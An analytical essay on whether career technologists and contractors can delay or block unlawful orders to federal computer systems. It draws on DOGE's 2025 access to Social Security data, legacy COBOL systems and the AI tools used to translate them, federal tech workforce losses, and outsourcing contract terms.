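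The administration also claims that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, lets it dismiss career employees despite civil service laws. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman rejected the claim, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). The question remains open. A full federal appeals court agreed in June to hear a case about such dismissals (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In another case, a judge has allowed a dismissed immigration judge's challenge to go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). If the administration wins, the right to refuse may give any career employee little protection.

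### A doubtful order on a Friday evening

Suppose Dunn's agency is American. On a Friday evening the director's aide tells the engineer who manages accounts to give a newcomer full administrator access to the pension database. The newcomer is on loan from another agency and also works for five others. The aide says the newcomer is there to modernise the system. Given what Bates and Cote wrote, the engineer has good reason to doubt that the newcomer is an employee of the agency or needs the pensioners' records, but she can't be sure.

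| What the engineer does | Criminal risk | Risk to her job |
|---|---|---|
| Creates the account | Very low, unless she knows the law forbids it | Low |
| Asks for the reason and legal basis in writing | Very low | Moderate, if the aide sees it as defiance |
| Refuses, but leaves colleagues' access alone | Low | High, with protection if the order really would break the law |
| Reports the order to an inspector general | Low, if she uses only records she may open | Moderate, with protection if her belief is reasonable |
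| Resigns and hands over her passwords | Very low | She loses it |
| Changes the passwords and keeps them | High | Very high |

The engineer has a strong financial reason to comply. Suppose, with invented figures, that she earns $120,000 a year and that creating the account carries a one in 1,000 chance of a prosecution that would cost her $200,000 in legal fees, fines and lost work. The expected cost of complying is $200. If refusing carries a 30% chance of losing her job and six months' pay, its expected cost is $18,000, 90 times as much. Doubling the Privacy Act's maximum fine would add at most $5 to the expected cost of complying, while cutting the chance of dismissal from 30% to 3% would take $16,200 off the expected cost of refusing.

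The administrator's best first step may be to ask the aide for the legal basis in writing. If he won't answer, she has evidence to support a refusal or a report. If he replies that the agency's lawyers have approved the access, her refusal will be harder to justify, and a prosecutor will find it much harder to prove that she knew the disclosure was illegal. So the aide may get the account sooner by sending her that assurance, even if the lawyers are wrong.

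## Undocumented knowledge of old government systems

If the engineer creates the account that Friday, the newcomer will be able to change anything in the pension database but won't know what most of its fields mean. Many agencies depend on legacy systems, old systems that are still in daily use and often poorly documented. Social Security's core software dates from the early 1980s, and only a few programmers still understand the details of its more than 60 million lines of code, according to the news organisation ProPublica. Much of that code is in COBOL, a business programming language from the late 1950s. The few people who understand such a system may be hard to do without even after someone else has their access, but how hard depends on what the director wants done.

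### What the source code leaves out

COBOL is fairly easy to read because its commands are English words such as ADD and MOVE. Anonymous federal technologists write in The Jackpot's *What It Really Takes to Migrate COBOL, and Why DOGE Will Fail* that the hard part is untangling decades of legislators' rules and programmers' small decisions. Hardly anyone wrote down the reasons behind these choices, so "people are essentially the documentation". The technologists' example is an employee with more than 50 years' service, the only person who can confirm how something should work.

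Suppose the program at Margaret Dunn's agency adds 4% to the pension of anyone with a 7 in a certain field. A 1978 law gave this supplement to nurses who had moved from an older hospital scheme. By 1996 no new nurse could qualify, so a programmer who was short of space reused the 7 to mark pensioners living abroad, and limited the supplement to pensions that began before 1996. The newcomer can see the 4% and the date in the code, but not why they are there. If he counts the 7s to find out how many pensioners live abroad, he will wrongly include nurses such as Dunn.

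Other knowledge isn't in the program. Each March, a clerk might take 300 remarried widows out of the automatic pension run and calculate their payments by hand, because the software has never handled them correctly. Her method would be recorded only in her calendar and a spreadsheet.

The order in which programs run matters too. Old systems do much of their work overnight in batch jobs, programs that each process a whole file and pass the result to the next. Suppose Dunn's pension is £1,000 a month, and one night the agency must apply a 5% increase and deduct £50 for an old overpayment. She gets £1,000 if the increase runs first (£1,050 less £50), but £997.50 if the deduction runs first (£950 plus 5%). Both programs are correct, and the right order may appear only in a separate schedule that no one has explained to a colleague for decades.

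### A missing date of death

In February 2025 Akash Bobba, a 21-year-old DOGE coder, sorted the people in Social Security's data by age and found more than 12 million listed as over 120. Elon Musk posted a screenshot of the results in a message about "vampires" collecting benefits, and President Trump later repeated the figures to Congress as evidence of probable fraud.

COBOL programs often fill an unused number field with zeros. Suppose a man's record lists 1886 as his year of birth and 0000 as his year of death. A newcomer might mistakenly read the zeros as "still alive," subtract 1886 from 2025, and conclude that he is 139 years old. The zeros mean only that nobody has entered a death. They don't show whether the man receives a pension, because the agency keeps its payment records in a different file.

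*Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023), an audit by the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General, had already found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no death information in the Numident database. Only about 44,000 of them were receiving payments. Many of those 44,000 were probably still alive, since the Census Bureau estimated that 86,000 people aged 100 or more were living in the United States. Most of the people not receiving payments had died before electronic death reporting existed. In about 623,000 cases, the agency had stopped the payments and recorded the death in its payment file but had never copied the date to the Numident.

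Like DOGE, some of its critics misread Social Security's records by guessing at what the data meant, even though they knew something about computers. They claimed that COBOL stores a missing date as 20 May 1875, which would make anyone without a birth date about 150 years old in 2025. Experts who had worked closely with the agency told PolitiFact that this was plausible. But COBOL has no date type or default date, as the programmer Michael Chaney points out in *COBOL, Dates, May 20, 1875, and Disinformation*. iter.ca's *There is no 1875 epoch* checked the theory against a sample of records that Social Security released in 2007. The sample had no spike of births in 1875, and the agency had removed thousands of people with birth years before 1870.

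Even the inspector general's staff, professional auditors with years of experience of the agency, made a mistake of this kind, so a newcomer certainly could. In 2015 they counted 6.5 million people aged 112 or older with no recorded death. The later audit found that this count had inadvertently included only people whose records carried one of two codes for claims filed before March 1972. Since 10.9 million people born before 1900 still had no recorded death, the 2015 count must have missed more than four million.

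The people who understood the records did not stop the false claim. Undocumented knowledge can prevent an honest mistake, but it has little effect on a leader who doesn't mind being wrong. Michelle Kowalski, an analyst, told ProPublica that she had to explain repeatedly to a DOGE employee why so many old deaths were missing from the records. Agency officials said Bobba knew that the people in his table weren't receiving benefits and had tried to tell Musk.

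### Attempts to replace the old systems

Agencies have struggled to replace these systems even when they wanted to. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) scored 69 systems and identified the 11 most in need of replacement. These were between 23 and 60 years old, and eight used outdated languages. The Treasury's two, aged 59 and 51, run on COBOL and assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, and GAO warns that fewer people now have the skills to support them. None of the 11 belongs to Social Security, although its COBOL has had most of the publicity.

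By February 2025, agencies had replaced only three of the ten systems on a similar list that GAO drew up in 2019. GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023) reports that the ten cost about $337 million a year to run, an average of about $34 million each. A major replacement costs much more, which may be one reason agencies keep putting the work off.

One of the ten systems on the 2019 list holds taxpayer data that many IRS processes depend on. The National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* says GAO had raised concerns about the system's old programming languages and about staff leaving. It suggests that the system may be the Individual Master File, the core record of taxpayers' accounts. The IRS put a partial replacement for that file into service in 2004, then abandoned it for a second project. In 2025,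 the Treasury was still reporting the system on the 2019 list as a legacy system.

DOGE planned to move much faster at Social Security. In March 2025 Wired's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months* reported that it wanted to migrate the agency's systems from COBOL, perhaps to Java, within a few months. An agency technologist told Wired that one of the big risks was "not paying someone at all and not knowing about it". A month later a person with knowledge of the project said it would take three years and cost about $1 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025).

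In September 2025 ProPublica reported that DOGE had not modernised the Social Security Administration's legacy software, which it had planned to do quickly. The agency's proposed budget for 2027 still includes that work in $1.9 billion of IT spending, according to FedManager's *SSA Staffing Cuts Fuel Union Push for Additional $3 Billion*. The plan may have failed because DOGE's leaders cared more about other things, rather than because they lacked the veterans' knowledge. The goal at the top of their whiteboard was to find fraud quickly.

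Other evidence suggests that veteran staff were less essential than they seemed. The Social Security Administration has lost a net total of about 8,000 employees since Trump took office, FedManager reports, and ProPublica found that experienced staff were especially likely to leave. The agency has still kept paying pensions. An old system can run for a long time without the people who understand it, as long as nobody needs to change it and nothing serious breaks.

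New leaders have also done things that the agency had treated as impractical, so when a veteran says something can't be done, a director has some reason to ask whether anyone has tried. The agency's website used to be offline for 29 hours a week. Commissioner Frank Bisignano told Tully (2026), in *Inside the radical revamp of Social Security*, that he had quickly got his engineers to keep it running around the clock. In 2015 the agency also decided against adding presumed deaths to the Numident, estimating that it would take 39 to 54 staff-years. But the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) announced that the agency had added 17 million dates of death since Trump took office. Even 54 staff-years is only 27 people working for two years, so the old obstacle was probably priorities more than knowledge.

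### AI models that read and translate old code

A newcomer who gets no help from the veterans can now ask an AI model what the code does. Insurance Journal describes engineers doing this and using AI to write the manuals that old systems lack. Kresimir Mudrovcic, a consultant whose team used such tools on a European government agency's pension system, compared them to a "very wise old colleague who knows everything". The consultancy McKinsey estimated that modernising one kind of financial system once cost more than $100 million, and that AI had cut this by well over half. Both sell this kind of work, so they have a reason to overstate its benefits.

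An AI model that reads only the code at Dunn's agency won't learn about the clerk's 300 widows. It might learn about them if the agency also gave it old emails, support tickets and spreadsheets, because much of the knowledge people call undocumented is scattered across documents that nobody has time to read. The rest exists only in people's memories, and nobody knows how much of it there is.

Translating the code is harder than explaining it. *SEDCoT* (2026) describes a "severe accuracy degradation" when AI models translate COBOL. Their training data contains little COBOL, because few organisations publish theirs, and some of the language's features have no close match in other languages. For example, variables can have starting values that no visible command sets.

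Rewriting an old program in a new language can also change its arithmetic. Suppose Dunn's pension is £847.45 and rises by 2.5%, to £868.63625. COBOL normally drops the extra digits when it stores the result, so she gets £868.63. A Java version that rounds to the nearest penny would pay her £868.64. Which amount is right depends on what the pension law says about fractions of a penny, and the original programmer may have known.

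*COBOL-Coder* (2026) presents a model trained on COBOL that substantially outperformed general-purpose models at writing the language and translating between it and Java. Experienced COBOL developers also found it more reliable, though the paper concludes that human oversight and knowledge of the wider system remain essential. AI models are improving quickly, so tests from early 2026 may already understate what a newcomer could do with their help.

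Better testing may threaten the veterans' position more than better translation does. SEDCoT translates a program, generates test cases for it and then repairs the translation. It uses symbolic execution, which works out what inputs would send a program down each possible path, and delta debugging, which narrows a failure to the part that causes it. The old program's outputs serve as the right answers, so people can copy a rule without knowing why it exists.

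*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025), which describes how a team evaluates IBM's translation tool, notes that no general method can prove that two programs always behave the same, so testing can't rule out every error. This limit applies equally to human translators, and an agency could reduce the risk by running both versions on last year's pensions and investigating every difference. But errors in rare cases would still affect many people. If a new system paid 99.9% of Social Security's 70 million beneficiaries correctly, it would pay 70,000 people the wrong amount.

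*Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026), by an IBM executive, argues that translating code is quite different from modernising the platform it runs on. IBM sells mainframes, the large computers that run much of the world's COBOL, so Thomas has an interest in making this argument. He still has a point, because even perfect translations of the two batch jobs at Dunn's agency would underpay her by £2.50 if someone ran them in the wrong order.

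The same comparison could help the director carry out an unlawful order. To cut one group's pensions permanently, he could run the altered program beside the original and check that only that group's payments had changed. He could do this without understanding how everyone else's pensions were calculated.

### Copying data, stopping payments and changing the rules

The delays in this table are rough judgements, for a newcomer who already has full access and gets no help from experienced staff.

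| Order | What the newcomer must understand | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the pension records | Where they are and how to export them | Hours or days |
| Stop Dunn's pension | Her pension number and a code that stops payment | Minutes or hours |
| Stop the pensions of a whole group | Which fields identify the group reliably | Days, or months if he wants to avoid mistakes |
| Change how the agency calculates pensions | The rules, the exceptions and the order of the jobs | Months or years |

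Copying records takes the least understanding of their contents, because a newcomer can take the whole file and work out the codes later, if at all. Bobba produced his table of ages just after arriving at Social Security. His inexperience didn't keep him out of the data, and the misleading use of his figures came afterwards. The veterans' knowledge therefore gives the director's critics almost no protection if he wants a list of their addresses.

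Stopping one person's payment is nearly as simple, and people do something similar by accident. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, 12,504 of the 5.6 million deaths that Social Security reported adding to the Numident were wrong. One cause is a technician typing the wrong number. A person wrongly listed as dead may lose a bank account, a loan or a tax refund. The harm can now spread further because the Treasury has connected the Numident to Do Not Pay, its system for catching improper payments, according to The Jackpot's *Social Security Database Added to Treasury’s Fraud-checking System*. Someone who can enter a false death doesn't need to understand the other systems that will act on it.

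A group is harder to target accurately. In October 2026 Social Security said it had filled in missing citizenship information on about 25 million records and was still correcting 8.5 million with the wrong status. An official who stopped payments to everyone marked as a foreigner could therefore cut off many citizens too. A longtime employee would know not to trust the citizenship field, and her warning might persuade a cautious director to wait.

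A reckless director could go ahead without this knowledge and let people complain. Bramwell reported an alleged DOGE proposal to give death dates to 2.7 million living people, which would have required a list of names and very little knowledge of COBOL. Bisignano told Congress in June 2026 that this had not happened, according to FedScoop (2026), but difficulty editing the records is unlikely to have been the reason.

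Experienced staff have the most leverage over an order to change payment rules when the agency's director also needs everyone else's payments to stay correct. If he wants a new formula that quietly reduces the pensions of people who have criticised the government, a mistake could leave a million others unpaid and expose the scheme. He therefore needs somebody who understands the system, and that person's refusal could delay him by months. He might shorten the delay by using AI tools or hiring a retired programmer, since organisations already call back former programmers when an old system needs work. Most of this leverage will disappear once the agency has replaced the system or documented it properly.

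Undoing the damage may take more knowledge than causing it. Restoring Dunn's pension may mean finding every file the S9 was copied to, working out the increases she missed and running the corrections in the right order. If the director has dismissed the people who know how to do this, Dunn may win in court and still wait months for her money.

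## How fast career technologists were replaced

Between 20 January and 31 December 2025, 19,519 technology employees left the US government, according to personnel data in Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). The net loss was 17,228, which implies that the government hired only about 2,300, or roughly one for every eight or nine who left. The few officials who could refuse DOGE's requests were much easier to replace than the staff who kept the systems working. At Social Security, an ally of DOGE was appointed to run the agency only 17 days after DOGE asked to come into the building.

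### Who left in 2025

The count covers workers in IT management, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications. The government laid off only about 450 of them. Many of the others retired, resigned or took the deferred resignation offer. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that 3,357 IT and telecommunications staff took the offer at the Defense Department, 1,462 at the Treasury, 643 at Agriculture and 600 at Veterans Affairs.

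The administration has stressed that most departures weren't layoffs. Many former employees say they quit because their offices had become toxic or because managers threatened to lay them off if they refused the offer to leave. Such an offer has an advantage over dismissals for a leader who expects resistance. If the most reluctant staff are also the most likely to accept, they leave without his having to identify them. Personnel data don't record employees' opinions, so it is hard to say how often this happened.

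The IRS shrank from roughly 103,000 employees to 77,428 by May 2025, according to an inspector general's figures reported in FedScoop. Its IT unit lost 25% of its staff, the same share as the whole agency.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal buildings and purchasing, was among the six agencies that lost the most IT management staff, although it is far smaller than the other five. In March 2025 it closed 18F, an office founded in 2014 that helped other agencies with their technology. A year later GSA was recruiting technologists again, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026). By February 2026 all six agencies were advertising IT jobs.

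The low hiring in 2025 was partly deliberate. The administration wanted four people to leave for every one it hired, and its personnel chief, Scott Kupor, said it had exceeded that goal. The 2025 figures therefore reflect how few technologists the government wanted to hire more than how quickly it could have hired them.

### Faster ways in

DOGE's people mostly avoided the ordinary hiring process. Some came as political appointees, and others as special government employees, a temporary status that normally allows up to 130 days' work a year and lets people keep outside jobs. Others were detailees, employees lent by one agency to another. Fortune (2025) lists the investor Antonio Gracias and the hedge fund manager Scott Coulter among the special employees and detailees at Social Security. A third, Marko Elez, resigned from the Treasury over reports of racist social media posts, and DOGE then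 rehired him and sent him to Social Security.

The government has argued in court that USDS employed DOGE's affiliates and lent them to agencies. Judge Bates thought this structure was unlikely to break the Privacy Act in itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*. Such a loan, called a detail, is quick because the person already works for the government. The newcomers often don't stay, though copying a database doesn't require a long stay. Only five of the 16 DOGE agents at OPM, the government's personnel office, still worked there by April 2026, Bloomberg Government reports, and the Labor Department said it had none left by autumn 2025.

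The government's main attempt to rebuild its technical workforce is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025. It recruits early-career engineers for two-year terms, and Kupor initially hoped to have 1,000 of them as soon as the end of March. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gives the number who had actually started work:

| Date | Tech Force staff at work |
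|---|---|
| May 2026 | 10 |
| June 2026 | About 60 |
| November 2026 | About 500 |

The programme's 500 engineers replace about 3% of the net loss in 2025, but it is still large by federal standards. The Biden administration's drive to recruit AI specialists hired around 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, a similar programme for young technologists, had 70 fellows in its 2024 class, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

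The hiring process caused most of the delay, rather than a shortage of applicants, since 6,000 people had applied by February. OPM tested candidates centrally, and agencies weren't used to hiring from a central list. In May, about 200 people had been hired but only ten had started. The programme also passed up experienced staff. Laid-off federal employees normally get priority for other government jobs, but not for Tech Force jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

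President Trump also created the National Design Studio in August 2025 to overhaul about 27,000 federal websites and digital services, MeriTalk reports. Its head, the Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia, told Dezeen that he reports to the White House chief of staff. The studio's staff, like the designers at the old USDS, are not obvious replacements for a database administrator.

### Seventeen days at Social Security

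Leland Dudek, who helped DOGE take over the Social Security Administration, was already on its staff. He joined in 2009 as an IT security official and was a mid-level adviser on fraud by the 2024 election. He thought the agency badly needed new technology and asked contacts at large technology companies to introduce him to people who might join DOGE. That December, one of them put him in touch with Steve Davis, Elon Musk's right-hand man, according to Hager's (2025) ProPublica investigation, *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security*.

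Tiffany Flick, the acting chief of staff, described the next events in a sworn declaration in *AFL-CIO vs SSA* (Flick 2025). On 30 January 2025 Dudek phoned to tell her that DOGE had contacted him and wanted to come to headquarters that day. She told him to have nothing more to do with it. On 3 February Michael Russo, who introduced himself to staff as a DOGE representative, became chief information officer. The same day he asked two senior executives whether they planned to take the deferred resignation offer and suggested that they should.

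Russo wanted to bring in Akash Bobba, the young coder whose table of ages later caused a lot of trouble, but problems with Bobba's background check took a few days to resolve. On 10 February, Russo, Davis and callers who said they were from the White House personnel office pressed the agency to give him access before midnight. Officials broke with normal practice and swore him in over the phone at about 9 p.m., but his credentials took longer.

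Career staff then tried to apply least privilege. They gave Bobba an anonymised, read-only copy of the Numident in a sandbox, a separate environment with no access to other data. Flick thought this was enough to answer DOGE's questions about fraud. But staff had prepared the copy in a hurry, and on 15 February Bobba reported faults in it. Russo demanded full access to the agency's data warehouse, which also held its benefit records, and repeatedly said that Bobba needed "everything, including source code".

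Flick told the chief information officer's staff not to grant Bobba access to the data until Russo explained to Michelle King, the acting commissioner, why Bobba needed it. Russo instead got an opinion from the federal chief information officer, a presidential appointee, that he could give Bobba all the agency's data. King asked for more details and got no answer.

The agency had put Dudek on leave on 14 February while it investigated his conduct. Two days later, the White House emailed King to say that the president had made Dudek acting commissioner. According to Fortune (2025), the president had passed over more than 150 higher-ranking supervisors. King and Flick both left. Flick understood that Dudek then gave Bobba and the rest of the DOGE team access to at least the data warehouse.

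King and her staff had held out for six days after the demand that they grant access by midnight. The White House could replace King, whose approval the staff were waiting for, without having to find another database administrator. It could also choose her replacement from within the agency, which had about 57,500 employees. Even if only one in 10,000 had been willing to help, there would have been about six candidates. Margaret Dunn's director could also search his own staff for someone willing to help.

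Full access to the warehouse let DOGE's people read and copy data but not change it. Russo swore in March that the team's access did not let it change beneficiary data or payment files. Even so, federal judge Ellen Hollander found that the agency had "disregarded protocols for proper hiring, onboarding, training, and access limitations", CBS News reports.

### What the newcomers did with the agency

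Some career officials had welcomed DOGE. Dudek taped a 20-foot chart of the agency's systems to the wall of its first office. Bobba traced the connections with his finger and asked who understood each part. But Bobba's superiors wanted evidence of fraud, and within days the team stopped consulting the chart.

Besides misunderstanding the missing dates of death, DOGE was wrongly suspicious when several benefits went to one Social Security number. Spouses and children can draw benefits on one worker's record, so if a worker dies and leaves a widow and two children, the agency may correctly make three payments under his number. Flick says her office offered briefings on how the agency prevents improper payments, but Russo seemed interested only in DOGE's questions.

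The newcomers found it easier to issue orders than to make them work. Dudek told ProPublica that Coulter, who led DOGE's team, had him close the Office of Transformation, which was developing an online application to replace many paper forms and interviews. The White House also told him to stop people claiming benefits or changing their bank details by phone. Staff had already planned a narrower fix, to check requested changes against a Treasury database of suspicious accounts. Over six weeks the agency changed its phone policy about half a dozen times and ended with nearly the same policy it had started with. When Dudek asked in a meeting who could make it easier to book office appointments online, an official replied that he had just fired the team that could do it.

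Dudek was also less obedient than his appointment suggested. In March he told a private meeting that he didn't "want the system to collapse", according to a recording ProPublica obtained. He says he began leaking DOGE's worst ideas to newspapers. When DOGE told him to cancel contracts under which Maine automatically reported births and deaths, he wrote a deliberately insulting email about the state's governor, expecting it to become public. It did, and he used the outcry to reinstate the contracts.

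His account is self-serving, and a White House spokesperson called him a disgruntled former employee who admits lying. But ProPublica also interviewed more than 35 current or recent Social Security officials and staff, and Flick's sworn account supports much of what he says about February. If he is telling the truth about Maine, his secret resistance reversed an order he might have been fired for openly refusing. It also frightened pensioners, who couldn't know that some of his alarming statements were a performance.

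The Senate confirmed Frank Bisignano as commissioner in May, and the agency dismissed Dudek in June. Several of DOGE's people stayed. By September 2025, about seven months after arriving as temporary outsiders, they held permanent jobs at Social Security, including its top technology posts. Edward Coristine, a 19-year-old DOGE member, had joined the agency that summer.

### Three clocks

How quickly an agency can replace a technologist depends on what it needs the replacement to do. The cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest three clocks, each measured from the newcomer's arrival or request:

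| What the newcomer needs to do | Examples | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Get an account | Two days at the health department, ten days at the Treasury, about two weeks at Social Security | Days |
| Copy data or stop payments | 35 days to get approval for the Numident copy, about two months before Social Security listed thousands of migrants as dead | Weeks |
| Run and rebuild a service | At least three years for many new Social Security staff to master one type of case, 11 months for Tech Force to reach half its target | Months or years |

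Copying a database may take only hours, so most of the 35 days was spent on forms and approvals. Administrators' refusals and procedural objections add the most time at this stage. They add little to the months or years needed to rebuild a service, where the main obstacle is the newcomers' lack of knowledge. DOGE's failed COBOL plan may illustrate this.

Courts have been too slow to stop newcomers from getting accounts. Judge Hollander temporarily barred DOGE from personal data at Social Security 32 days after Dudek's appointment. The team had already had weeks to read and copy what it wanted, but the order could still interrupt longer projects.

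The director in Dunn's case could dismiss his whole database team on a Monday and have a newcomer stop her pension by Friday. Losing experienced staff would eventually hurt him, but too late to protect Dunn, because he might not need them until the annual pension increase, when someone has to change everyone else's rates.

### Service after the departures

Nextgov/FCW reports that the departures slowed the modernisation of key tax systems and left a health benefits programme for postal workers at risk of operational failure. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in January 2026 that the government had not "seen major system disruptions across the board", which counts against predictions of an immediate collapse.

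The administration argues that the government lacked technical skills long before 2025 and that its new recruits will fix this. OPM promised that Tech Force would send top engineers to work on the government's most complex problems, with training from technology companies. In an announcement from GSA (2026), the agency's head, Edward Forst, spoke of delivering "the most skilled technology workforce in the history of the U.S. government." Neither statement includes a measure of results.

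In July 2025 Social Security Commissioner Frank Bisignano said that the average wait on the agency's phone line had fallen to six minutes, 80% less than in 2024. ProPublica found that the average counted people who used a chatbot and chose a callback as having waited zero minutes. The agency says that self-service and callbacks handle 90% of calls. If those callers all count as zero and the other 10% each wait an hour, the average is six minutes. The average could therefore be accurate and still be of little use to someone who needs to speak to a person.

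The agency also moved 1,000 field office employees to the phones, which left fewer people for complicated cases. In December 2026 it was still short of phone staff and was permanently reassigning hundreds more employees, according to Federal News Network's *Hundreds of SSA employees facing permanent, forced reassignments* (2026). Callbacks and round-the-clock website access probably improved service for many people. They are weaker evidence that the new technologists could replace the old ones, because neither required rebuilding the system that calculates pensions.

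### What staff counts leave out

Even the basic totals are uncertain. In December 2025 OPM expected about 317,000 federal employees to have left by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025), but OPM's later data recorded 352,285 departures. Official figures also counted people on administrative leave as active staff, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE*. An administrator who took the deferred resignation offer in February might therefore still have appeared on the payroll in September, months after she stopped working.

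Job grades are a poor guide to skill. Tech Force recruits enter at grade GS-14, near the top of the main federal pay scale, and earn $150,000 to $200,000. A person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the experience typical of that grade. OPM's first recruit had graduated from college the year before. A talented graduate may soon write better software than the veteran who left, but would still have to learn why a pension record contains a particular value.

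Loyalty is even harder to measure. Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, fears that the government will replace nonpartisan experts with loyalists, but the hiring figures can't show whether he is right. A recruit on a two-year term might be easier to pressure because she lacks a career official's job security, or harder to pressure because she always planned to return to a well-paid private job. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that a House bill in November 2026 proposed a faster route from such fellowships into permanent posts. That could keep useful skills in government, but fellows who hope for a permanent post also have a reason to please the managers who might offer it.

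The counts also leave out people who stay but stop objecting. Suppose an agency has 100 administrators, 20 of whom would openly refuse an unlawful order. Ten of the 20 leave, and the agency replaces them with ten newcomers who would comply. The other ten objectors, having watched their colleagues go, decide to keep quiet. The agency's records show only 10% turnover, but none of its 100 administrators would now openly refuse an order to stop Dunn's pension.

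## Contractors who run government systems

Many of the people who run federal computers work for contractors, so counts of federal staff leave them out. If Margaret Dunn's agency had outsourced its pension database, the director would need a company's engineer to edit her record. A company can refuse on behalf of all its engineers at once, which no civil servant can do, but it can lose the contract.

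### How much of the work contractors do

The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, according to GAO, and about 80% of that goes to running and maintaining existing systems. Contractors' share of the labour is harder to determine. The Congressional Budget Office said in 2015 that it knew of no comprehensive count of the contracted workforce in any field.

As a rough estimate, suppose the government employs 100,000 technologists, each costing $200,000 a year with benefits. They would account for $20 billion of the $100 billion total, leaving $80 billion for outside suppliers of labour, equipment, software and cloud services. If a third of that $80 billion pays for labour at the same rate, contractors supply about 133,000 people, more than the government's own technical staff. These are round assumptions, but even if government staff cost twice as much, suppliers would still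 receive 60% of the money.

### Who holds the credentials

In an outsourced version of Dunn's agency, the agency owns the data and probably the top-level cloud account, whose holder can lock everybody else out. The main contractor's engineers, some of whom work for a subcontractor, use the privileged accounts daily, and a cloud company controls the underlying machines. The agency's own staff for the system may be only a security officer and a few contract managers. Its caseworkers can still enter an S9 through the ordinary form, so the director needs the contractor only if they refuse or he doesn't want them involved.

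An official who wants something done on a contractor-run system would normally approach the company's project manager. If an engineer objects, the manager can give the task to a colleague, and the agency may never learn that anyone refused. If the manager and the company's executives object too, the agency could lose everyone who understands the system. Outsourcing therefore makes an individual engineer less likely to be able to block an order by refusing it, but it may give the company that power.

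### Contract terms

Under federal procurement rules, only a contracting officer, who has written authority to sign contracts, can change what a contractor has to do. The director usually isn't one. The rules also generally prevent an agency from supervising a contractor's staff as if they were its own employees. An engineer who gets a phone call about Dunn can therefore properly reply that the request must go through the contracting officer. This reply creates useful delay and paperwork, but it is a weak check if the contract already covers database changes "as directed", because a single change then looks like routine work.

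The government can also terminate a contract for convenience, without alleging any fault. It then pays the company for completed work and reasonable winding-down costs, but not for the profit the company expected to make on the remaining work. On a five-year contract worth $20 million a year with an 8% profit margin, termination after the first year would eliminate $6.4 million in expected profit. The company's executives would know this, so the director can put pressure on them without mentioning termination.

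Other standard terms keep the service running. Contractors generally have to keep working while a dispute with the government is being resolved. For services that an agency considers vital, another clause can require the outgoing company to help its successor for up to 90 days after the contract expires, so a company that objects to an order may have to train the people who will carry it out. No contract can require a company to commit a crime, but a company that stops work over an order that turns out to be lawful could face termination for default and a bill for the extra cost of replacing it.

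Contractors' employees have less protection than civil servants. Most American private-sector workers can be fired without a stated reason, and an agency can often remove someone from a contract by cancelling their access badge. When Congress wrote the main whistleblower law for contractor staff, 41 U.S.C. 4712, it protected people who disclose wrongdoing but left out the right to refuse an unlawful order, which federal employees already had. Yet the Privacy Act's criminal penalties treat contractor staff who operate an agency's record system as agency employees, so they share the legal risk of complying with an order that violates the Act.

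### Outsourcing as protection against strikes

British officials in the 1980s saw the weaker position of contractors' staff as an advantage. In the Treasury's 1988 review of how strikes might affect government computers, Mueller noted that an outside organisation, BTAT, ran the system that cleared freight through major ports and airports. Up to £1.65 billion a month in customs duties depended on it. The operators were not civil servants, and recent legislation had made them much less likely to strike in sympathy with civil servants. Customs had also arranged for an outside firm to run its new CHIEF project, which officials thought had removed much of the strike risk there.

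The benefits department was considering something similar for its unemployment benefit computers, where 600 people worked. Companies had offered to do the work with far fewer people, and officials noted that contracting it out could put it "beyond reach of CS [civil service] unions".

The Treasury argued in its paper that this protection could sometimes justify contracting out even when it cost more than keeping the work in-house. But it also warned that contracting out might provoke strikes, and would help only if the contractor's staff were less likely to stop work. The Government Actuary's Department, which used an outside computer bureau, thought the bureau's staff "would hardly be likely" to strike against the government.

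The officials had pay disputes in mind, and their paper is evidence of what they expected from outsourcing, not of whether it worked. But their reasoning also applies to unlawful orders. A contractor's engineer has no union colleagues in the benefits office to warn her about the director, and may not know enough about pensions to see that Dunn's suspension is improper.

### Google, Chef, Microsoft and Palantir

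Employees of technology companies have sometimes done what the British officials feared, though usually over a customer's policy rather than their own pay. In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. That June, executives said Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019 and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

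The protest changed Google's policy for some years but didn't stop Maven. Other contractors continued the work, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the most prominent of them. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. By August 2026, its Gemini model was on the Pentagon's AI portal, where Grok and ChatGPT joined it (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

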